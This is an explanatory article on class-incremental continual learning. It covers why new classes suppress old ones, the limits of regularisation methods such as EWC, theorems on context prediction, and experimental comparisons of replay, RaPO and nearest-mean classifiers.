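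A person can often tell whether a suspicious cluster is a new class by looking at a few of its images. If they show bicycles in snow, the camera's model needs more training under an existing label, but if they show delivery robots, somebody has to decide whether to add a label and collect examples for it.

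## A new class arrives with labels: why training becomes a different problem

Suppose the city wants its street camera to report delivery robots, and its engineers collect a thousand labelled images of them. They add a fourth output unit and train the network on the new images alone, because they have deleted the old footage. The network soon recognises robots, but it also starts to label pedestrians as robots. This can happen even if the engineers protect everything the network had learned about pedestrians.

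### How new examples push old classes down

The gradient for each score is the predicted probability minus the target, so a training example raises the score of its own class and lowers all the others. Guo, Liu and Zhao (2023) point out in *Dealing with Cross-Task Class Discrimination in Online Continual Learning* that when the current data contain only new classes, the gradients on the old classes' scores are all positive, so every example lowers those scores.

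Training on a new class can quickly change a network's answers. Suppose a network has two old classes, A and B, and a new class, C. At first it can't tell C from A, and it gives typical examples of both a score of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that training changes only the biases, the constants that the output layer adds to each score, with a learning rate of one. The network then trains on two examples of C.

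| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores at the start | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Probabilities | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Gradients | 0.67 | 0.24 | −0.91 |
| Scores after one step | 1.33 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Probabilities | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Gradients | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.70 |
| Scores after two steps | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.61 |

C now has the highest score. Because a bias adds the same amount for every input, the network also classifies the typical example of A as C, although it has received no new data about A. An example of A is still classified as A only if its original score for A was more than about 2.73 points above its score for C.

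In a stream with fixed labels, the same rule corrects an imbalance between the scores. Suppose the network has only the labels A and B, and a new context brings both in equal numbers. If every example gets a score of 2 for A and 1 for B, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. The gradients for the two scores are −0.27 and 0.27 on an example of A, and 0.73 and −0.73 on an example of B. They average 0.23 for A and −0.23 for B, so training lowers A's score and raises B's. Once the two scores are equal, the average gradients are zero and the biases stop changing.

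For any class $j$, the average gradient on its bias is

$$\bar p_j - q_j,$$

where $\bar p_j$ is the average probability that the network gives the class and $q_j$ is the class's share of the training data. With fixed labels, the push on a class stops when the network predicts it as often as it occurs. An old class that is missing from the new data has a share of zero, so the push continues for as long as the network gives that class any probability at all.

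Training also changes the output layer's weights. Lesort, George and Rish (2021), in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*, write the score of class $j$ as

$$o_j = \lVert z\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert \cos\alpha_j + b_j,$$

where $z$ is the feature vector, $w_j$ the class's weight vector, $\alpha_j$ the angle between them and $b_j$ the bias. A class can therefore win because its weight vector is long or its bias is large, even if another class's vector points in a better direction. When they trained a network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, two classes at a time, the lengths and biases ended up clearly out of balance in favour of the last two.

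The same paper describes a different and usually milder kind of forgetting when the label set is fixed. Training on new kinds of bicycle can turn the weight vector for "bicycle" away from features that mattered for older kinds. But examples of every class are available together, so training can adjust the vectors jointly to keep them from interfering with each other.

The push on old classes can reach the features too. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, analyse a simplified network in which each feature, such as "has wheels", corresponds to a vector $v_i$ and is active to a degree $f_i(x)$ in an input $x$. With cross-entropy loss, training on new classes adds the following term to the change in $v_i$:

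$$-\eta \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{old}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[p_c(x)\,f_i(x)\bigr]\,w_c .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the average is over the new data. The term moves the feature away from the weight vectors of the old classes, so the feature supports those classes less. If the network at first mistakes delivery robots for bicycles, training on robots makes wheels contribute less to the label "bicycle".

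The term becomes negligible if the new images don't activate the feature, or if the network gives them almost no probability of belonging to the old classes. New classes that look nothing like the old ones therefore cause less forgetting. With a squared-error loss, the push depends on the raw scores rather than the probabilities, and Masip and colleagues expect more forgetting.

Replay restores some of the missing upward pushes, but often too few. Guo and colleagues split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into a stream of ten groups and trained on ten new images and ten stored ones at each step. By the last group, the ten stored images covered 90 old classes, so each old class appeared about once every nine steps, while each new class appeared about once per step. The downward pushes on old classes outweighed the upward ones. Equalising the number of images per class didn't fully solve the problem,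 because the network already fitted the stored images so well that they hardly lowered the scores of the new classes.

### The comparison that training never makes

One response is to protect the old output units. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the engineers freeze the biases of A and B. Each example of C still raises C's bias, from 0 to 0.91, then 1.71, then 2.36. The model now classifies the typical example of A as C after three steps instead of two.

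Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, give a general argument for why protection isn't enough. It concerns parameter regularisation, of which elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the best-known method. EWC adds the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

to the loss, where $\theta_i^*$ is the value of a weight after the earlier training, $F_i$ estimates how much that weight mattered, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. The argument has five steps:

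1. If nobody tells the network the context at test time, the correct class of an input must outscore every other class, old or new.
2. Training in the first context makes the old classes outscore each other correctly on old inputs.
3. Suppose that regularisation preserves this result perfectly.
4. An old input's correct class must also outscore each new class, so that $\langle \phi(x_{\text{old}}), w_{\text{old}}\rangle > \langle \phi(x_{\text{old}}), w_{\text{new}}\rangle$. Checking this takes both the old input and the new class's weights. During the first context, those weights don't exist yet, and during the second, the old input is gone.
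5. Training can therefore never check or enforce this condition. Protecting the old weights preserves the boundaries among the old classes, but it can't create a boundary between old and new ones.

A classifier needs four kinds of comparison, and only one is out of reach:

| Input | Its class must outscore | When training can check this |
|---|---|---|
| Old | The other old classes | First context |
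| New | The other new classes | Second context |
| New | The old classes | Second context |
| Old | The new classes | Never |

Training can therefore prevent the model from classifying robots as pedestrians, but not from making the reverse mistake. The easiest way to satisfy the comparisons available in training is to raise the "robot" score on every image, as happened with C in the example.

If the condition in step 4 is false when the second context begins, training changes $w_{\text{new}}$ and may well make it true, though nothing in training indicates which changes would help. The paper's claim that the learning algorithm can't change the condition is therefore too strong. Its argument shows that regularisation can't guarantee success, not that it must always fail.

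The paper illustrates the argument with four points in a plane and an output layer without biases. The first context contains the point (−1, 1) from class 0 and the point (1, 1) from class 1. The weight vectors (−1, 0) and (1, 0) separate them, and the learner then keeps these vectors unchanged. The second context contains (0, −2) from class 2 and (−3, −2) from class 3, which the vectors (1, 2) and (−1, 3) separate. The paper then checks the point (−1, 1) and finds that it now goes to class 3. Working out every score shows that the other old point is lost as well:

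| Point | Correct class | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Score for 2 | Score for 3 | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, −2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 | 0 or 1 |
| (−3, −2) | 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 | 0 |

Both new points are assigned to old classes. Ordinary training would have prevented this, but the example compares the new classes only with each other, even though the old weight vectors are still available.

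Correcting this flaw doesn't prevent errors on the old points. With the vectors (9, −3) for class 2 and (−6, 0) for class 3, each new point's correct class scores higher than all the others, but the network still assigns (−1, 1) to class 3 and (1, 1) to class 2. With (1, −3) for class 2 and (−2, −2) for class 3, it classifies all four points correctly. A learner that has only the new points can't determine which pair of vectors is better for the old ones. Here, minimizing cross-entropy loss on the new points would favor the first pair over the second, because the first has the lower loss.

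The features can have the same problem. Lesort and colleagues describe a network that first learns to tell white cats from black cats, and later white dogs from black dogs. It can do both by colour alone, so neither context requires it to learn what distinguishes a white cat from a white dog. Regularisation would then preserve a colour detector. A network already trained on many animals may have features that separate cats from dogs, but its output layer would still lack the comparison between old inputs and new classes.

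Lesort's doctoral thesis, *Continual Learning* (2020), restates the argument geometrically. The robot images form a cluster of points, and a line separates them from the pedestrians, whose images are gone. If the line moves to the far side of the robots, all the robots still lie on one side of it, so the robot images can't reveal that the pedestrians are now on that side too.

The thesis also clarifies the argument's scope. The two contexts may share some classes, since the problem affects any two classes that never occur in the same context. But the argument covers only learners whose memory contains no old data and no model of that data. This excludes replay, whether the old examples are stored or generated. It also excludes classifiers that keep an average feature vector for each class, because the average is a simple model of the old data.

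*Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a more accurate penalty on the weights would not fully stop training on new classes from suppressing old ones. The paper splits the gradient of a new example into a part that teaches the new classes and a part that suppresses the old ones. The suppressing part varies between examples, but the penalty depends only on the current weights. It therefore adds the same correction for every example and can at best cancel the suppression on average.

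EWC ignores how pairs of weights jointly affect the old loss. One test used a network small enough to calculate this effect for every pair. Even with this information, the loss over all the classes fell at first and then rose again as training on the new classes continued.

### Choosing the context and choosing the class

The missing comparison leaves the network poor at working out which context an input belongs to, even if it can still choose well within each context. Kim and colleagues separate these two abilities. They call choosing the right class once the context is known within-task prediction, and working out the context task-id prediction. In the terms used here, these are *within-context prediction* and *context prediction*. If class $j$ belongs to context $k$, then

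$$P(\text{class } j \mid x) = P(\text{class } j \mid x, \text{context } k)\; P(\text{context } k \mid x).$$

Given a picture of a cow, the network that learned cats and dogs first, then cows and horses, might assign a probability of 0.60 to the second context and, within that context, 0.95 to "cow". The probability of "cow" among all four animals is then 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. Perfect within-context prediction would raise this only to 0.60, whereas raising the probability of the second context to 0.95 would raise it to 0.90.

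Four theorems develop this idea. Each ability is measured by its cross-entropy loss on an input, so lower is better. $H_{\text{within}}$ and $H_{\text{context}}$ are the losses for the two kinds of prediction, and $H_{\text{class}}$ is the loss for choosing among all the classes.

**Theorem 1.** If both kinds of prediction are good, the classifier is good:

$$H_{\text{within}} \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ H_{\text{context}} \le \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad H_{\text{class}} \le \varepsilon + \delta .$$

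This follows because the logarithm turns the product into a sum. For the cow, the losses are 0.05 within the context and 0.51 for the context, which add up to 0.56, the negative logarithm of 0.57.

**Theorem 2.** Context prediction and out-of-distribution detection limit each other's losses. Suppose each context $k$ has a detector that estimates the probability that an input belongs to it, with a loss $H_{\text{OOD},k}$. If $H_{\text{context}} \le \delta$, then using the context probabilities as detectors gives $H_{\text{OOD},k} \le \delta$ for every context. In the other direction, if $H_{\text{OOD},k} \le \delta_k$ for every context, then dividing each detector's output by the sum of all the outputs gives a context predictor with

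$$H_{\text{context}} \le e^{\delta_{k_0}} \sum_k \bigl(1 - e^{-\delta_k}\bigr),$$

where $k_0$ is the input's true context.

The sum in this bound grows with the number of contexts. Suppose every detector gives a probability of 0.9 to the right answer. With two contexts, the detectors output 0.9 for the true context and 0.1 for the other, so the true context gets 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. With ten contexts, the nine other detectors output 0.1 each, so the true context gets only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.5. Detectors therefore have to improve as the label set grows to keep context prediction as good as it was.

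**Theorem 3.** Combining the first two results gives a bound for the whole classifier:

$$H_{\text{class}} \le \varepsilon + e^{\delta_{k_0}} \sum_k \bigl(1 - e^{-\delta_k}\bigr).$$

**Theorem 4.** Conversely, if $H_{\text{class}} \le \eta$, there exist a within-context predictor, a context predictor and a detector for each context, all with losses of at most $\eta$.

Any classifier that covers all four animals already contains a context predictor, because adding its probabilities for "cow" and "horse" gives the probability of the second context. The predictors in Theorem 4 therefore don't have to be separate parts of the network, but the classifier can't be good if its context predictor is poor.

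The theorems assume that classes don't overlap, so every possible input belongs to exactly one class and one context. This assumption suits clear photographs of animals better than symptoms such as a fever and a cough, which an old disease and a new one can both cause. The product would still hold for a patient with these symptoms, because each diagnosis belongs to one context. But the symptoms would not determine the context, so even an ideal context predictor would have some loss. With fixed labels, a learner can ignore the context as long as the labels keep their meaning.

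The theorems describe a finished classifier, not how to train one, but they help explain why regularisation falls short. Regularisation protects what the network needs to distinguish classes within an old context, but Kim and colleagues note that it doesn't train the network to recognise inputs from outside that context. Replay does better because the stored images serve as examples of outside inputs while the network learns the current context.

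Experiments testing the theory combined HAT, a method that reserves parts of a network for each context, with different ways of detecting unknown inputs. On CIFAR-10, split into five pairs of classes, HAT was 96.7% accurate when given the context. With ODIN, an older detection method, it was 62.6% accurate without the context. With CSI, which also trains the network to distinguish images from rotated copies of them, accuracy rose to 98.7% with the context and 87.8% without it.

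Dividing accuracy without the context by accuracy with it gives a rough estimate of how accurately the context is predicted, which rose from about 65% to 89%. Better context prediction therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain. CSI changes how the network learns its features as well as how it scores unknown inputs, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of detection. A more limited test on CIFAR-100 added ODIN to nine trained systems without retraining them. In eight of the nine, accuracy without the context rose or fell with the quality of detection, although most of the changes were small.

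### Old digits in new classes

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, measured the two abilities separately. They trained a network with one output layer for all ten digits, first on handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9. They then tested it on new images of 0 to 4 and averaged the results over three runs. "Context known" means that the network only had to choose among 0 to 4.

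| Protection | Correct, context known | Assigned to a new digit | Correct among all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| EWC | 84.4% | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| Hidekel and Raviv's regulariser | 93.5% | 0.0% | 93.5% |

As intended, EWC preserved most of the network's ability to tell the old digits apart, which the network trained without EWC had largely lost. But even with EWC, the network assigned nearly every old digit to a new class, because the new classes got higher scores.

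EWC appears to have protected the right weights. Hidekel and Raviv found that its importance values ranked the weights almost exactly by how much they mattered for the vulnerable outputs, with a rank correlation of 0.996. The penalty roughly halved the squared drift in the old digits' outputs, both in the most vulnerable directions and in the others, but this was not enough to keep the new scores below the old ones.

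Their own regulariser removed the confusion completely. After each context, it stores a set of *probe inputs* from that context, along with the outputs $f^{\text{ref}}$ that the network gives for them. It also identifies the $k$ combinations of outputs, $u_1, \dots, u_k$, that later training is most likely to disturb. During later training, it adds the penalty

$$\frac{\mu}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Bigl(u_j^{\top}\bigl[f(\theta)-f^{\text{ref}}\bigr]\Bigr)^2$$

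for each earlier context, where $f(\theta)$ is the network's current output for the probes and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty.

A network could also avoid this confusion by never predicting a new digit. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same method reached 77.9% over all ten digits in a longer test with the digits in five pairs. A network that learned nothing after the first pair could reach only about 20%.

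Although the method is a form of regularisation, its success doesn't refute the 2019 argument, which depends on the old inputs being gone when the new classes arrive. The probes are stored old inputs. Their recorded outputs cover all ten units, including those for digits the network has yet to learn, so the penalty can respond when training on sevens starts to raise the score for "seven" on a stored image of a two. EWC can't make this comparison between old inputs and new classes. With 50 protected combinations, accuracy in the five-pair test rose from 71.8% with 20 probes to 87.9% with 100.

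Methods that do well without storing old inputs are harder to reconcile with the argument. HAT combined with CSI stores no old images, yet it reached 87.8% on CIFAR-10. The part of the network that learns cows and horses never trains on cats, but it also learns to distinguish its own images from altered ones, so it may give cats low scores too. De Haan and colleagues' method stores only the old weights and their importance. In their method, the protection of old weights influences the network's activity while it processes each new example, rather than adding a penalty to the loss. On digits split into five pairs, this method reached 51.4%, while EWC scored 19.8%, about what a network gets if it knows only the last pair.

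Neither method can check its scores for new classes on old inputs during training, so both depend on what the network learned about one set of classes carrying over to inputs from another. This is more likely to work for cats and lorries than for cats and foxes, and the engineers need some old images to test how well it worked.

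## The same data with fixed and with growing labels: what experiments measured

A network can learn the same handwritten digits in the same order with either two fixed labels or ten labels that arrive in pairs, so comparing the two shows how much harder new labels make learning. In 2022, van de Ven and colleagues ran this comparison on the digits and on a harder collection of photographs.

### The 2022 experiment

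For the digit test, they divided the ten digits at random into five pairs and trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on one pair after another. In the fixed-label version, all five pairs shared two output units, one for each digit in a pair. The growing version had ten output units, one for each of the ten digits. They ran the test 20 times, with new random pairs each time.

The photographs came from CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes were divided at random into ten groups of ten. The network had either ten or 100 output units. Its first five layers were trained on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with different classes, and then frozen. This test was run ten times.

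Replay could store 100 examples of each class, which is less than 2% of the digits but 20% of the photographs. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) stores no examples. While the network learns from new images, LwF also trains it to keep producing the outputs it would have produced for those images before.

The last two columns of the table show what share of the gap between the two baselines, no protection and joint training, each method closed.

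| Data | Method | Accuracy, fixed labels | Accuracy, growing labels | Gap closed, fixed | Gap closed, growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No protection | 60.13% | 19.89% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | EWC | 63.03% | 20.64% | 8% | 1% |
| Digits | LwF | 71.18% | 21.89% | 29% | 3% |
| Digits | Replay | 93.75% | 88.79% | 87% | 88% |
| Digits | Joint training | 98.59% | 98.17% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs | No protection | 18.42% | 7.71% | 0% | 0% |
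| Photographs | EWC | 21.65% | 8.24% | 11% | 1% |
| Photographs | LwF | 29.45% | 25.57% | 39% | 42% |
| Photographs | Replay | 39.00% | 37.57% | 72% | 71% |
| Photographs | Joint training | 46.85% | 49.78% | 100% | 100% |

EWC scored 42 points lower on the digits when the labels grew, but most of that difference comes from guessing. Random guesses are right half the time with two labels and a tenth of the time with ten. (For the photographs, the figures are 10% and 1%.) Suppose a network remembers only the last pair of digits, which makes up a fifth of the test. With ten labels, it scores 20%. With two, it also gets about half of the other digits right by luck, which gives

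$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.60.$$

These are almost exactly the scores of the network with no protection. It had forgotten about as much in both versions.

EWC closed little of the gap with fixed labels and almost none when the label set grew. It could still distinguish the two classes within a pair, reaching 99.06% accuracy on the digits when the context was given, but it has no way to compare old classes with new ones. Replay makes that comparison during training, and it closed about the same share of the gap in both versions.

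Results also depend on how a method uses its stored examples. A-GEM stored as many as ordinary replay did, but used them only to prevent updates that would raise the loss on them. With growing labels, it reached 65.10% accuracy on the digits, compared with 88.79% for ordinary replay.

It is harder to explain why growing labels made LwF nearly useless on the digits but not on the photographs, since it stored no old images in either test. Perhaps the new photographs are similar enough to the old ones that training the network to reproduce its earlier outputs on them helps it keep recognizing the old classes.

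Joint training shows that having many labels doesn't in itself make the task harder. On the photographs, its accuracy was 49.78% with 100 labels and 46.85% with ten. The ten labels stood for arbitrary groups of classes, so one label could cover apples, buses and whales, and the network still had to learn what all 100 classes look like. Converting the 100-label network's answers into groups would also give at least 49.78% accuracy, because a correct class always gives the correct group.

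Arbitrary groups are a poor model of the bicycle camera, because a bicycle in snow has much more in common with a bicycle in sunshine than an apple has with a bus. The experiment may therefore understate what a learner gains from fixed labels that correspond to real categories.

### What changed with pretrained models

The networks tested in 2022 had little or no prior training. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Lou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested six training methods on Qwen2-VL, a pretrained model that takes an image and a written instruction and answers in text. The instruction lists every class name introduced so far, and the model must choose one. At each stage, the model trained on only five labelled images per class and had no access to earlier data.

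Four of the methods use supervised training, which shows the model the right answer. The other two use reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Lou and colleagues noticed that equally correct answers could differ greatly in how far they had drifted from the previous stage's model. Their own method, RaPO, rewards answers that have drifted less:

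$$R(y) = R_{\text{task}}(y) + 0.5\,e^{-20\,D(y)}.$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ rewards an answer $y$ for being correct and in the right format. The drift $D(y)$ is the log-probability of the answer under the current model minus that under the previous one, averaged over its word pieces, with negative values counted as zero. The bonus for a correct answer is 0.5 with no drift and 0.07 with a drift of 0.1. RaPO also keeps a running estimate of how much rewards vary, so that update sizes don't jump when a new stage begins.

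The table compares ImageNet-R, whose 200 classes arrived in ten stages, with DomainNet, whose 345 classes were fixed and came in six visual styles. Forgetting is again the average drop from best to final accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | New classes: accuracy | New classes: forgetting | Fixed labels: accuracy | Fixed labels: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no protection | 64.5% | 39.8 | 63.1% | 1.3 |
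| EWC | 62.5% | 37.8 | 63.1% | 1.3 |
| GRPO | 74.7% | 20.0 | 64.5% | 0.3 |
| RaPO | 85.9% | 4.7 | 66.3% | 0.2 |
| Joint training, supervised | 89.6% | – | 67.8% | – |
| Joint training, GRPO | 91.5% | – | 68.5% | – |

With fixed labels, ordinary supervised training finished less than five points below joint training, so the model hardly needed protection against forgetting. When new classes arrived, the same training finished 25 points below. RaPO removed most of the forgetting on ImageNet-R but still lost 19.1 points on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. In object detection, where the model must also locate each object, supervised training lost 13.4 points over five stages of new classes and about half a point over four visual styles.

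Fixed labels alone don't guarantee low forgetting on DomainNet. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, a method called MoE lost 17.9 points on DomainNet, although it was the most accurate method on their real-or-fake image benchmark.

### Does less confusion explain the difference?

Lou and colleagues say the difference arises because a fixed label set avoids confusion between classes from different stages. They cite the 2022 experiment for this explanation and don't test it themselves. Their two settings also differ in other ways that could affect forgetting.

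One difference is that every DomainNet class came back with five new images in each of the six styles, whereas each ImageNet-R class appeared in only one stage. Repeated training could preserve a class even if confusion were not a problem.

The number of stages also differed, and it has a large effect on accuracy. When the 200 classes of another collection, ImageNet-A, arrived in 20 stages instead of 10, the accuracy of supervised training fell from 28.2% to 14.2%.

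A less obvious difference is that the list of names in the instruction grew from 20 to 200 on ImageNet-R but stayed at 345 on DomainNet. If a model correctly labels about 95% of the first stage's images when choosing among 20 names, and about 90% when choosing among 200, its measured forgetting is about five points even if its weights never change. In 2022, van de Ven and colleagues found little difference between making all the output units available from the start and adding them as classes arrived. However, their networks had never encountered the later classes, whereas a pretrained model may already associate many of the added names with images.

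Prior training may also have taught the model much of what it needs when labels are fixed. In *Online Versatile Incremental Learning*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) examined a pretrained vision transformer on images of household objects recorded in different sessions. Its intermediate features grouped the images by session, but its final features grouped them by object. If Qwen2-VL's features do the same, the model has little to learn when a familiar object appears in a new style. It may also have good features for a new class, but it still has to learn when to choose that class's name over the old ones.

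A more direct test keeps the new classes and changes only how easy it is to tell the stages apart. *Make Domain Shift a Catastrophic Forgetting Alleviator in Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) compares streams that divide the classes in the same way, with and without a separate visual domain for each stage. Most methods forgot much less when every stage had its own domain. This supports the confusion explanation, because the domain reveals which stage an image came from. However, this would be a poor way to train a network for a product. If all the cats are photographs and all the cows are drawings, the network can succeed by recognising drawings, and it may then fail on a drawing of a cat.

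### The order in which classes arrive

The size of the cost also depends on which classes arrive together and in what order. Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, took six classes and divided them into three stages of two. This allows

$$\frac{6!}{(2!)^3} = 90$$

different sequences, few enough to test them all. The table gives results for classes from CIFAR-100. Its last column shows what a researcher would have reported after following the common practice of trying three random orders.

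| Method | Pretrained | Worst of 90 orders | Best of 90 orders | Range over three random orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | No | 12.5% | 39.0% | 26.2–27.5% |
| MEMO | No | 21.8% | 56.7% | 36.5–51.2% |
| Hide-Prompt | Yes | 72.5% | 91.2% | 79.7–90.7% |
| RanPAC | Yes | 98.5% | 98.8% | 98.7–98.8% |

EWC's results varied by about one point across three random class orders, but the true range was 26 points. Pretraining didn't always make results stable, and Hide-Prompt's still varied with the order. The results of RanPAC, which compares inputs with class templates, barely depended on it.

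Testing every order is impossible on a full benchmark, since 100 classes in ten stages allow about $10^{92}$ orders. Lai and colleagues therefore use the similarity of the class names to choose one order that should be easy and one that should be hard, and add a random one. On the bird photographs, testing these three orders widened the measured range of a pretrained method called L2P from 66.2–68.6% to 59.8–76.0%.

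Lai and colleagues' easy orders put similar classes, such as apples and pears, in different stages. This is surprising if confusion between stages is the main problem, because training then never compares the classes that are hardest to tell apart. Their explanation is that a network has to change less when the next stage resembles the last one. For most of the methods they tested, this benefit apparently outweighed any extra confusion. In the experiment with separate domains, however, making the stages less alike reduced forgetting. Both results can be true, because that experiment changed the style of the images and measured forgetting, while Lai and colleagues changed the grouping of the classes and measured final accuracy. Together, the results suggest that confusion causes only part of the loss in performance when new classes arrive.

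Entire datasets can also arrive in different orders. *PatchAdaNet* (2026) presents five image collections, each with its own classes, in four orders. The average accuracy of its convolutional network ranged from 26.7% to 66.6%, and that of its vision transformer from 52.1% to 67.6%.

Order also matters with fixed labels. In the 2022 digit test, EWC's average of 63.03% had a standard error of 1.58 points over 20 runs, which implies individual runs typically differed from the average by about seven points. The random pairing determined both which digits shared a label and when they arrived, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

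### What a fair comparison would hold constant

Researchers often test the same method with fixed and with growing label sets, but on different data. For example, *Memory-Efficient Continual Learning with CLIP Models* (2026) uses CIFAR-100 and ImageNet for new classes and DomainNet for fixed labels. Any difference in scores between the two settings therefore reflects the images as well as the labels.

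A dataset with several classes in several domains avoids this problem. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Incremental Learning*, illustrate the idea with a grid of six classes and four domains, which they divide into stages by class, by domain or by a mixture of both. With eight classes and four domains, the stages could also be equally large:

- In the fixed-label stream, each of four stages contains all eight classes in one domain.
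- In the growing stream, each of four stages contains two classes in all four domains.

By the end, both learners have trained on the same images and must choose among the same eight labels, so chance accuracy, the final test and the result of joint training are the same for both. The researchers would also have to use the same model, number of training steps and memory, and always measure forgetting with all eight labels as options. They should repeat both streams in several orders, including some chosen to be hard.

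The labels should correspond to real categories. *General Incremental Learning with Domain-aware Categorical Representations* (2022) uses a version of CIFAR-100 whose labels are 20 broad categories and whose domains are the narrower classes within each category. A new domain therefore adds a new kind of example to a category the network has already learned, whereas the labels in the other 2022 experiment were arbitrary groups.

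The grid still doesn't control for one difference, the return of every label at every stage of the fixed-label stream. A third stream could show how much this repetition matters by starting with all eight classes in one domain and then including only two of them in each later domain. The label set would stay fixed, and the network would learn to distinguish all the classes at the start, but it would get little further training on most of them. If forgetting were much higher than in the original fixed-label stream, repetition would explain much of the advantage of fixed labels.

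Researchers could test the confusion explanation by counting how many wrong answers name a class from another stage. Lou and colleagues give only a few examples. In one street scene, the model trained with GRPO found a bicycle after the first stage. After the last stage, it missed the bicycle but found a traffic light, a person and a car, all classes from later stages.

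## Ways to add a class to a trained model

When engineers add "delivery robot" to a street camera's labels, the system needs a way to distinguish robots from pedestrians, and training on robot images alone doesn't provide one. The engineers can include old examples in the training, or they can have the system compare the classes when it labels an image, by scoring the image against all of them at once. This choice determines what they have to store and which errors remain.

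### Replaying old examples

Replay compares old and new classes during training. The engineers keep a few labelled examples of every class, add an output unit when a new class arrives, and train on batches that mix new images with stored ones. Training on both lowers the "robot" score for pedestrian images and the "pedestrian" score for robot images.

Replay memory is usually small. In *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) tested many methods on five streams of new classes, mostly starting from the same pretrained network. Replay methods could store 200 images for a dataset with ten classes and 2,000 for datasets with 100 or 200 classes. DER++, a widely used replay method, averaged 66.9% accuracy after the last stage, compared with 81.3% for joint training. With half the memory, DER++ fell to 62.2%.

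Storing only a few images of each old class biases the network towards new classes. When the last ten classes of CIFAR-100 arrive, a memory of 2,000 images holds about 22 for each of the 90 old classes, while each new class has 500. If training draws at random from all 7,000 images, a new class comes up about 22 times as often as an old one. For an image that fits one old class and one new class equally well, the loss is lowest when the network gives the new class a probability of about 96%, although the two classes are equally common in the test. Drawing every class equally often removes this imbalance, but Guo and colleagues found that some bias remains.

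Gupta and colleagues point out that keeping old data may also violate privacy rules in medicine and finance. Storage can be a security problem too. When only a few examples are kept per class, each one has a large influence on the classifier, which helps an attacker who plants a false one.

Engineers who can't keep old images may be able to generate substitutes. In *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020) trained a second network, a generator, to produce images like those in the training stream. When new digits arrived, the generator produced images of the old ones, the existing classifier labelled them, and both networks trained on the mixture. This requires storing two networks but no data.

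Replay worked even when the generated digits were few and crude. When digits arrived in pairs, one generated image for every 128 new ones was enough to beat every tested method that didn't use replay. Retaining a class seems to take much less evidence than learning it. When the researchers reset the classifier before each new pair, so it had to relearn the old digits from generated images, a few poor images were no longer enough. On photographs, this standard form of generated replay failed even when the network was given the context. Van de Ven and colleagues did better by generating internal features instead of pixels.

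Another solution is to recreate images of old classes with a large pretrained image generator. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* (2026) introduces DREAM, a method that stores text descriptions of the training images. A vision-language model writes the descriptions, which include colours, poses and backgrounds, and a frozen text-to-image generator later turns them back into pictures. Simply mixing these pictures with real images of new classes gave an average accuracy of only 33.3% on CIFAR-100 in ten stages. Because all the old-class images were synthetic and all the new-class images were real, the network learned to tell synthetic from real, and it assigned real photographs of old classes to the newest classes.

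DREAM removes this shortcut by generating pictures of the new classes too. This lets it find the five main directions in feature space along which real and synthetic images of the same class differ, and it shrinks all features by 80% along them. Combined with a step that aligns the two kinds of image, this raised accuracy to 69.7%, close to the 70.5% of joint training. Removing those directions completely gave only 56.9%, apparently because they also carry information about the classes.

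The correction assumes that real and synthetic images differ in the same way for old classes as for new ones. The generator must also be able to produce images of the class from a description, which is more likely for a bicycle than for a newly discovered disease.

### One template per class

A *nearest-mean classifier* compares classes only when it has to label an image. A frozen network turns each training image into features, and the classifier averages the features of each class. A new image gets the label of the class whose mean is closest to its own features.

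Suppose each image has two features, and the means are (2, 4) for "pedestrian" and (7, 2) for "car". Three robot images arrive, with features (2, 1), (3, 0) and (4, 2). Storing their mean, (3, 1), completes the training. The table gives squared distances for three test images.

| Test image | Features | To pedestrian | To car | To robot | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
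| Robot | (4, 1) | 13 | 10 | 1 | Car | Robot |
| Walking pedestrian | (2, 5) | 1 | 34 | 17 | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| Crouching pedestrian | (3, 2) | 5 | 16 | 1 | Pedestrian | Robot |

The old means have not moved, so the boundary between pedestrians and cars is unchanged. But the classifier now mislabels the crouching pedestrian, because the new class covers that part of the feature space. So a classifier can lose accuracy on an old class without forgetting anything about it.

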